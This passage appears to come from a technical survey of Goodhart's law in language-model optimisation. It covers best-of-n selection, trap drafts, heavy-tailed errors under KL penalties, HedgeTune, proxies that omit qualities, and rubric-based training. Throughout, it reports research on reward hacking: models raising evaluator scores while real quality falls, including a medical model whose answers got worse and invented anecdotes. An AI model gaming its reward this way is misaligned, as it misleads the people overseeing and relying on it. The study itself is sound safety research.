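| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns differ by at most six percentage points, so the normal model works quite well for four drafts. But the reference scores are themselves only a proxy for quality, and a test with four drafts can't show what happens with hundreds.

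GPT-5 chose poorly partly because its scores often tied. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible gain from choosing between them, up from 21%. But in a stricter test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

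The drafts in a real best-of-n system usually come from a single model, so they may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot with four answers from one model to each of 24 prompts, the evaluator's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The exact figure is unreliable because the sample is tiny and the reference scores came from GPT-5.2.

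*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests evaluators of research agents, also found that the evaluators were less accurate when picking the correct run from a larger set than when scoring one pair at a time. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates but at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

### One bad draft in a hundred

Now suppose that one draft in every 100 has a feature that earns it a higher score than any ordinary draft, but its true quality is −1, or one standard deviation below average. The feature could be the kind of ornate nonsense that OpenAI's models rated highly in Heilig's tests. The other 99% of drafts are unchanged, and the correlation for them is still 0.7.

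If any of the n drafts is a trap, the evaluator picks it. The chance that none of them is a trap is 0.99ⁿ, and in that case the expected quality is 0.7 e(n), as before. Overall, the expected quality is

$$0.99^n \times 0.7\,e(n) \;-\; (1-0.99^n)\times 1$$

With 16 drafts, the chance that none is a trap is 0.851. The ordinary drafts contribute 0.851 × 1.24 = 1.05 and the traps subtract 0.149 × 1 = 0.15, leaving 0.90.

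| Drafts | Chance of no trap | Contribution of ordinary drafts | Contribution of traps | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 1.05 | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 52.6% | 0.86 | −0.47 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 7.6% | 0.15 | −0.92 | −0.77 |

The chosen draft's expected quality peaks at about 15 drafts. With 100 drafts, the chosen one is hardly better on average than a random draft, and with 256 it is much worse, even though its score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows.

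An ordinary test of agreement would barely detect the traps, because they lower the rank correlation between score and quality only from about 0.68 to 0.65. The same evaluator is useful for choosing among 16 drafts but harmful for choosing among 256, so a developer needs to know how many drafts there will be to judge whether the evaluator is good enough.

Even if traps were of average quality, expected quality would still fall from 1.05 with 16 drafts to 0.15 with 256, because a trap would displace much better drafts. The frequency of traps matters more than their quality. If only one draft in 10,000 were a trap with quality −1, expected quality with 256 drafts would be 1.91, almost the same as with no traps. Very rare traps therefore pose little danger to best-of-n at the numbers of drafts people normally use, though they could still matter in training.

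### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the correlation between score and quality among only the top-scoring candidates changes as the selection gets stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, so that a higher score no longer indicates higher quality, and strong if it becomes negative, so that the highest scores go with lower quality.

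Which of these occurs depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly very large errors become rare. If drafts must reach a minimum score, a poor draft needs a larger error than a good one to reach it. The question is how far each kind of draft will then exceed that minimum.

With normal errors, the larger the error a draft needs to be selected, the less its error typically exceeds that minimum. Good drafts therefore keep an advantage even near the top. The correlation in the selected group goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and average quality continues to rise.

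With exponential errors, which have a somewhat thicker tail, drafts that pass the minimum score exceed it by the same average amount, however large an error they needed to reach it. Once the minimum is higher than the best possible quality, a higher score no longer indicates a better draft. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.9, the average quality of the selected drafts rises to about 0.86 as the minimum increases, then stays there. This is a case of the weak law.

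Power-law errors have a much heavier tail, and the average amount by which drafts exceed the minimum score grows in proportion to the error they needed to reach it. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this excess is two-thirds of the required error. If the minimum is 3, drafts of quality 1 need an error of at least 2, and those that reach the minimum score 4.33 on average. Drafts of quality 0 need an error of at least 3, and those that reach the minimum average 5. Among the drafts that reach the minimum, the worse ones score higher on average. As the minimum rises, the average quality of the drafts that reach it first improves, then drops sharply, and finally returns to the average of all drafts.

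The effect of the error's tail depends on how heavy it is relative to the tail of quality. If both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the top scores come mostly from exceptionally good drafts, and the correlation between score and quality among those drafts approaches 1. This could happen in a task such as finding a mathematical proof, where a few attempts are far better than the rest, but it is less plausible for edits of the same essay.

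Even in the strong case, the selected draft is on average no worse than a random one, as long as the error is independent of quality. Improving a draft without changing its error raises its score, so a better draft is always at least as likely to be selected. This holds whether or not the error has a heavy tail. The argument doesn't apply to the trap draft because its large error comes with low quality.

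### A rule of thumb for how finely to select

From their power-law results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a warning against selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

which is the same quantity as ε. For a correlation of 0.9, they give this limit as the top 49% (the exact figure is 48.4%), which is roughly the better of two drafts. For 0.99 it is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, roughly the best of 100 drafts, one would need a correlation of 0.99995.

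No evaluator of essays comes close to that. But the rule assumes that the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived it for very small errors and left out constant factors, and an ε of 0.48 is not very small. The rule also concerns the point where the correlation within the selected group breaks down, and at that point the selected drafts can still be much better on average than a random draft.

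Other assumptions lead to very different limits. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the score remains a useful guide down to about the top two in a hundred billion. With a correlation of 0.7, the rule's limit exceeds 100%, which would rule out any selection. Yet Landesberg's five evaluators had correlations of 0.70 or less within a prompt, and choosing the best of four answers by their scores still helped. The rule is not a reliable way to choose n and is best read as a warning that a high correlation on ordinary drafts does not justify very fine selection.

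### Errors that depend on quality

An evaluator's errors are probably related to a draft's quality. For example, an ornate phrase can raise the score while making the draft worse to read.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. They first let the two be jointly normal with some correlation. If quality varies more than error, selecting on the score still raises quality without limit, even though the correlation between score and quality among the top drafts goes to zero. They call this case benign. The formula ρe(n) still holds, because it needs only score and quality to be jointly normal. Dependence can change ρ and even make it negative, but a test on ordinary drafts would reveal that.

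In the other example, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors occur mainly on low-quality drafts. As the minimum score rises, average quality falls toward the lowest possible value, a worse outcome than any independent error can produce. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Once the minimum is high enough, raising it tenfold cuts average quality by a factor of 100 for one tail and 1,000 for a lighter one.

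That comparison is a little misleading for best-of-n, because fewer drafts reach a given score when the tail is light. If the same fraction of drafts is selected in each case, their average quality is, in the limit, the same for every tail in the example. A lighter tail is therefore not more dangerous to a developer who chooses n and takes the highest-scoring draft.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that when an evaluator's error depends on a draft's quality, stricter selection can make expected quality fall without limit. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so the evaluator is equally accurate on good and bad drafts by those two measures. But the error has a heavier tail for worse drafts, so as selection gets stricter, the top scores come from worse and worse drafts.

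They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user and overlooks most of the user's tendency to become addicted to what it shows. They drew 100,000 versions at random and chose between them using a measure that correlated 0.8 with the true goal. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version with the highest measured value scored 986. They built this example to show the effect, so it isn't evidence of how common such failures are.

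### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when a score's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty used in training may not prevent a model from getting a very high average score without any improvement in quality.

The model can raise its average score substantially with little KL divergence from the original model by occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores and otherwise behaving as before. Suppose that under the original model a score above t has probability 1/t³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion outputs. If the new model produces them once in 1,000 outputs, its average score rises by about 15, because scores above 10,000 average 15,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, because the model is unchanged 99.9% of the time. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the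 same rise would require a KL divergence of more than 110.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality. The increase is unlimited if quality has no upper bound.

They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts by a Llama model were close to normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, which are unlike anything a language model would normally write, the evidence was ambiguous. They then searched for token strings with very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, a small gain for a KL divergence of about 13. A better search might find a string that raises the score more for the same divergence, but these tests give no sign that heavy tails are a practical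 problem for such models.

Training experiments had nevertheless found that true quality can fall when a model is optimised too far against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors depend on quality, and they give an example without heavy tails. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores very good and very bad drafts exactly right, but its scores for drafts with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2.

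Of the drafts that score above 4, fewer than one in 500 are really that good. Only about 3 drafts in 100,000 are, while about 1,800 in 100,000 are middling drafts that score above 4 because of a lucky error. However high a developer sets the minimum score, the average quality of the selected drafts stays below 1. This happens even though the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality and makes no mistakes about excellent drafts.

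Bounded scores, such as marks out of ten, prevent the heavy-tail problem but not traps, which can still receive the top mark. In the example with one trap in 100, a model could learn to write only traps at a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the original model. Best-of-256 has a similar divergence, about 4.5 by the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. A penalty on divergence would prevent the model from learning to write only traps if it kept the model well below that level, but it would also limit how much the model could improve.

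### The possible courses of quality as n grows

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to describe every course that true quality can take as the number of drafts increases. Their main theorem concerns methods, including best-of-n, in which a single setting steadily shifts the choice towards higher scores. It states that average true reward then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four possibilities:

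- Quality rises throughout.
- Quality rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- Quality falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- Quality falls from the start.

The theorem allows four outcomes, including steady improvement, so the title Khalaf and colleagues gave it, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result. Under its conditions, the theorem rules out a curve that repeatedly rises and falls.

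As printed, it covers any bounded true reward, and that is too broad. Suppose that drafts between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score have quality 1, as do those above the 99th, and all others have quality 0. The expected quality of the best of n is then

$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.99^n$$

This gives 0.41 for one draft, 0.63 for three, 0.29 for 25 and 0.95 for 300, so the value rises, falls and rises again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results for log-normal errors also suggest this pattern, though they caution that the calculation may be unreliable.

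The theorem also requires that true quality change direction at most once as the score rises. The example with one trap in 100 meets this condition, because quality rises with the score until the traps at the top, and the quality of the chosen draft has a single peak, at about 15 drafts. Whether real evaluators meet the condition has to be tested. An evaluator that overrates padding at one score level and invented anecdotes at another might violate it.

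Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found the same four patterns for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if a right answer outscores every wrong one. Going from one answer to two improves accuracy if the evaluator scores a random right answer above a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many answers, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers produce the highest scores.

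If the scores in each group are normal, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the more variable scores. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^\star = e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

where d is how much higher the right answers score on average, and s is how much larger the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is. Suppose that right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossing comes at about 3,000 answers. If it is 1.5, the crossing comes at about seven. This is only a rough scale, and not the exact number that maximises accuracy, but a developer who slightly misjudges the variability of wrong answers could clearly get the safe number badly wrong.

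### Finding the turning point

The hacking threshold is the point beyond which more selection lowers true quality. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune for finding it. The method starts from a set of outputs that have both an evaluator score and a true-quality score, and it converts each evaluator score to a percentile u, between 0 and 1. If r(u) is the true quality at that percentile, the expected quality of the best of n is

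$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

because the winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. HedgeTune looks for the n at which this stops changing, which is the solution of

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones. With 16 drafts, it changes sign at about the 94th percentile. Increasing n therefore makes winners from below that percentile less likely and winners from above it more likely. At the turning point in quality, the resulting gains and losses cancel. A standard numerical search finds this n, and the method rounds it to a whole number for best-of-n.

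HedgeTune needs true-quality scores, including enough near the top of the ranking, but it doesn't need access to the generator's internal probabilities. In the trap example, 300 randomly chosen drafts would contain about three traps on average, but 5% of such samples would contain none. A developer with a sample containing no traps would conclude that more drafts always help. Raters' time would be better used on extra drafts that the evaluator scores highly.

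Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an expensive evaluator could supply the true-quality scores. HedgeTune would then find the point where the cheap evaluator's scores start to diverge from the expensive one's. If both evaluators give high scores to the same bad drafts, HedgeTune would not detect the error.

The HedgeTune experiments have this limitation. In the more realistic one, small reward models scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model, trained on human preferences, stood in for true quality. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. In others the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, and the best policy was not to use them to select responses at all. These results show that the calculation works when the true scores are available, but people did not rate the chosen responses.

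A developer can also select less aggressively without reducing the number of drafts. Soft best-of-n picks a draft at random but gives higher-scoring drafts a better chance, and HedgeTune can set how strongly the score counts. Khalaf and colleagues tried this in an artificial test where the score was accurate except among the top 5% of responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more drafts, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

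Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that requires no data on true quality. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the evaluator's scores, treats the group with the higher average as the right answers, and uses the formula for n* to decide when to stop. The rule works only if the evaluator scores the better group higher. If a cluster of bad answers gets the highest scores, the rule treats them as the right ones, so it doesn't protect against traps.

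*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far developers optimise it. HedgeTune locates such a point, but under easier conditions. Best-of-n only chooses among drafts that the generator could already write, so people can collect and rate examples of what stronger selection would pick. Further training can make a model produce outputs that were practically absent from any earlier sample, and which may therefore have no ratings.

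Maier and colleagues also think the strong form of Goodhart's law is the plausible default under heavy optimisation. The mathematics doesn't settle this, because much depends on how an evaluator's errors relate to quality among its highest-scoring outputs. For most evaluators, nobody has measured that relationship.

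## Evaluators that leave out something readers value

An evaluator that measures vivid detail perfectly can still make essays worse if readers also care about accuracy and the score leaves accuracy out. A generator optimised for that score will use words for detail that it could have used for accuracy. Measuring detail more precisely would not help, because random error does not cause the problem.

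### What happens to a quality that earns no points

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general case. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but every attribute uses a shared, limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine changes the world gradually, and its objective converges to the highest achievable value.

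If this process settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute in that state is at its minimum. Suppose accuracy, which is uncounted, were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce accuracy slightly without losing points and use the freed resources to add detail, which would gain points. The score could therefore still rise, however much the person lost in the exchange, so the process would not have finished.

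An attribute at its minimum may still be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the final state must be bad. Their main theorem covers worlds in which pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, eventually leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this. In such a world, the machine will drive utility below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and every optimisation method that reaches the highest possible score.

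In one example, a website's designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers count only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, a system that optimizes for those two ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. Counting any other pair gives the same total.

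The loss of accuracy in an essay is also limited, because an essay can't be less accurate than completely false. Whether the final version is worse than the first draft depends on how much readers care about the accuracy it lost.

### A 500-word essay

Suppose that an essay has exactly 500 words. The writer spends d of them on vivid detail and the rest on accuracy, meaning correct dates, sources and the qualifications that keep a claim true. Readers value both with diminishing returns, and they give accuracy twice the weight:

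$$V = \sqrt{d} + 2\sqrt{500 - d}$$

The evaluator counts only detail and gives a score of d/50, so an essay that is all detail gets ten out of ten.

| Words of detail | Words of accuracy | Score | Reader value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | 0.5 | 48.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 2 | 50.0 |
| 200 | 300 | 4 | 48.8 |
| 300 | 200 | 6 | 45.6 |
| 400 | 100 | 8 | 40.0 |
| 500 | 0 | 10 | 22.4 |

In a first draft with 25 words of detail, one more word of detail adds about 0.10 to reader value and takes away about 0.05 through lost accuracy. At 100 words the gain and the loss are equal, and at 400 words the gain is 0.025 and the loss is 0.10. Readers lose just 1.2 points between 100 and 200 words, but 17.6 points over the last hundred words of detail. Once the evaluator's score passes about 4.2, readers would rather have the first draft.

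A test on drafts with at most 100 words of detail would not reveal this, because the evaluator ranks those drafts exactly as readers do.

The evaluator also gives a score of 2 to both an essay with 100 words of detail and 400 of accuracy and one with 100 words of detail and 400 of padding, although the first has a value of 50 to readers and the second 10. Wang and colleagues describe evaluators as a lossy compression of what people want, in which very different texts can receive the same score. A generator can then produce whichever of those texts is easiest.

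### When a partial score still helps

Most first drafts contain some padding, which a generator can replace without removing anything readers value. For example, a draft with 25 words of detail, 225 of accuracy and 250 of padding has a reader value of 35. Replacing all the padding with detail raises the value to 46.6 and the score from 0.5 to 5.5. After that, more detail comes at the expense of accuracy, but readers still prefer the revision to the original until the score passes 9. A developer who stopped before then would have improved the essay, even though the score ignores accuracy.

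A partial score can also work when the counted and uncounted qualities improve together. An exact date or a named source makes an essay both more vivid and more accurate. Suppose that every word of detail also does half the work of a word of accuracy. Reader value is then

$$V = \sqrt{d} + 2\sqrt{500 - d/2}$$

which is 49.2 for the first draft, peaks at 54.8 with 333 words of detail, and is still 54.0 when the whole essay is detail. Here even complete optimisation leaves readers much better off than they were at the start.

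Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this case because it assumes that the machine can always reduce an uncounted attribute without reducing a counted one. That assumption is reasonable for a generator that can make things up. The anecdotes GPT-4 invented for the college essay, for example, were detailed but untrue.

### Changing the score as the text changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can do better by updating the proxy. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the gain in utility for each extra unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, small increases in the proxy also increase utility. In the 500-word essay, the evaluator would reward detail only until the draft has 100 words of it. If a draft already has 200 words of detail, the evaluator would reward accuracy instead.

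This guarantee requires the person to know the current sensitivities and to check in often enough that the machine can make only small changes between updates. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up an uncounted attribute only when doing so helps increase a counted one. An inefficient machine might destroy a great deal of accuracy to add one more vivid phrase. If the person has to plan for the worst such machine, the best policy is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

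The other remedy is to hold fixed the qualities that the score leaves out, so that any rise in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. In the draft with padding, an instruction to keep every factual statement would stop the generator at 275 words of detail, before it did any harm. But this works only if someone knows which qualities to protect, and a quality is usually left out of the score because nobody thought of it or could measure it.

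### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a small Qwen model they had trained on medical questions, using a rubric for each question and a fairly accurate evaluator to apply it. Three stronger models compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

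On a seven-point scale, and without the rubric, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but got worse by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. Overall quality dropped by 1.02.

The rubrics help explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or to correctness that the evaluator had to check. In HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics that physicians wrote, 76.1% of the weight rewarded containing something. Even an expert who can list the facts an answer should include can't list every way it might mislead or ramble.

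These answers had no word limit and became much longer during training, so the shared resource was probably the reader's time and attention, which every added sentence uses up. The evidence is limited because language models, not people, made the comparisons without the rubric, and because the link between the weights and the decline is a correlation. But the result can't be explained by language-model evaluators' frequent bias toward longer answers, because here they preferred the shorter ones.

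Adding the missing quality to the rubric may not be enough if the score is a weighted sum. Suppose a crucial warning is worth 5 points and each of eight minor facts is worth 1. An answer with all eight facts and no warning scores 8, while one with the warning and two facts scores 7. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a weighted sum increased the coverage of medical answers but made them less appropriate than the untrained model's. Requiring answers to satisfy groups of criteria together improved appropriateness without reducing coverage. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) keeps the sum but has the evaluator reset the weight of each fault so that the penalty is at least as large as what the answer could gain by adding more content.

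### When a higher score can never do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what would make a proxy completely safe to optimise. They compare policies, or ways of behaving, such as a language model with a particular set of weights. Let J₁ be a policy's average true reward and J₂ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

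$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

A proxy that leaves something out can pass this test. For example, a robot might be able to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy gives one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that earns more points is never worse for the owner. If it gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is better for the owner.

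The safe version depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten gets 1.9 rooms clean on average but earns only 0.9 points, so the proxy now gives the worse policy a higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every random policy, a proxy can be hacked unless it gives all policies the same reward, which makes it useless, or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This case naturally fits language models, because they choose words partly at random and training can change the probabilities by tiny amounts. Restricting the set to policies with near-maximum proxy reward doesn't prevent hacking, because small changes in every direction are still possible within it.

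Limiting the choice to a finite set of policies helps. For any true reward, and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. This proxy gives some policies equal scores but never ranks a worse one above a better one. An editor choosing between five finished drafts could safely use a score like that. But the theorem guarantees only that such a score exists, and a given evaluator may still rank a worse draft above a better one.

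The definition is so strict that it also counts harmless proxies as hackable. Suppose that a generator can put at most 100 words of detail in the 500-word essay, so more detail is always better. If it writes 0 or 100 words with equal probability, its average score is 1 and the average reader value is 47.4. If it always writes 45 words, the score is 0.9 and the value is 49.4. The first approach scores higher but gives readers less value, so the proxy is hackable. Yet a generator that maximised the score would always write 100 words of detail, which is also best for readers. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. They still recommend validating any policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

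*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse result than that policy. The score in the original 500-word example is hackable by this standard, because reader value falls from 48.6 to 22.4. When detail also contributes to accuracy, the score is hackable only under the stricter definition. Going from 333 to 500 words of detail lowers reader value by 0.8 points, but it stays above its starting level. The looser definition is more useful to a developer deciding whether to run a loop at all.

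### Four ways for a score to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures of proxies into four types by mechanism. Several types can occur at once.

Regressional failure is the winner's curse familiar from best-of-n sampling. The top-scoring essay out of 50 is probably good, but chance error probably also raised its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

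In extremal failure, a relationship that held for ordinary texts breaks down at unusually high scores. In the 500-word example, the evaluator rewards detail, which improves a typical draft but not one that is already mostly detail. Extremal failure can happen because the evaluator relied on a simplified rule that worked well enough on the texts people had tested, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp.

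Causal failure occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it, and the optimiser changes the feature directly. Students with relevant experience tend to include specific anecdotes, so anecdotes are a sign of a thoughtful essay, but a generator can add an anecdote without having had the experience. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, an evaluator may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

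Adversarial failure occurs when someone with a different goal exploits the measure. An applicant who learns that a college's evaluator favours stories of hardship may write one whether or not it is true. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the designer creates the conflict by rewarding an agent according to the measure, as in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak for deliberate manipulation, and says its results might not hold for more capable ones.

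Each type of failure has to be handled differently. Averaging repeated marks can reduce regressional failure. To find an extremal failure, people have to read texts with unusually high scores. To find a causal one, they can compare two versions of a text that differ only in the feature the evaluator rewards. When an evaluator leaves out a quality readers value, the failure is usually extremal or causal.

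### Limiting the optimiser

A developer who can't repair the score can still limit how hard the generator optimises it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a very imperfect proxy can be useful to an optimiser with limited capabilities, even where a fully capable optimiser would cause a disaster by pursuing the same proxy. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

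In their model, the proxy contains a limited amount of information, measured in bits, about what the designer wants. It judges only outcomes and not how the agent reached them, much as an essay evaluator sees the finished text and not whether its stories are true. The baseline is the best result an agent could expect if it knew nothing about either its environment or the designer's wishes. Several policies may be equally good on this basis, and P₀ chooses between them at random. The limited agent picks the distribution over policies, P, that maximises

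$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. With a small λ, the agent stays close to P₀. Dividing by λ gives the standard training objective with a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/λ and P₀ in place of the original model.

The theorem is that for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some λ make the agent do better than the baseline on average. It applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and when policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in practice, since otherwise the information could not help. For example, two essay plans may look equally promising to a generator with no information about its readers. Even a slightly informative score will favour the better plan more often than the worse one.

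But the theorem does not guarantee that every imperfect evaluator is useful under light pressure. In the 500-word example, light pressure helps a generator that starts with 25 words of detail but harms one that starts with 200, because beyond that point every added word of detail makes the essay worse. Limiting optimisation can only keep that harm small. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right λ or to predict the size of the gain, which could be tiny.

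The claim about disaster depends on stronger assumptions. Marklund and colleagues first show that a safe proxy for a fully capable agent would need an impractical amount of information if the designer's rewards for different outcomes are independent. Learning that one outcome is bad would then reveal nothing about similar outcomes. This assumption fits essays poorly, since a reader who objects to one false anecdote will probably object to others. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that a safe proxy could still need an impractical amount of information.

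Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an optimiser also limits the good it can do. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works. Their theorem about disaster does not cover that case, because it assumes the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The suggestion is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of updating the proxy.

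## Training a model on an evaluator's scores

Unlike best-of-n, training changes what the generator writes. If the evaluator rewards a flaw found in one draft in a thousand, training can spread that flaw to nearly all drafts. In an experiment on school mathematics, evaluators accepted a growing share of a generator's answers while its accuracy stayed flat or fell. Results from open-ended work are more mixed, and they are harder to interpret because most of those studies use another language model in place of a human reader.

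### How a score changes the generator

Most recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, that needs less memory. One training step goes like this:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The evaluator scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
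4. The algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that every token (a word or part of a word) becomes slightly more likely if its answer had a positive advantage, and slightly less likely if its answer had a negative one.

If the G answers in a group have scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four essays with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in an essay gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the score. If the best essay got its 8 because of an anecdote, training also makes its spelling mistakes more likely. Over thousands of prompts, these accidental effects mostly cancel out, and training reinforces whatever regularly accompanies a high score.

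A cap limits how much each update can change the model. Once a token in a good answer has become, say, 20% or 30% more likely than when the generator wrote it, the algorithm stops rewarding further increases in that update. Developers can also add the KL penalty, though several of the experiments below leave it out.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. If three essays get 7.0 and the fourth gets 7.1, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, more than the essay with an 8 had in the first example. So even a slight evaluator preference can steer training when the answers are otherwise tied.

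### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which three OpenAI researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised a generator against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

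The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the researchers fitted one curve for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

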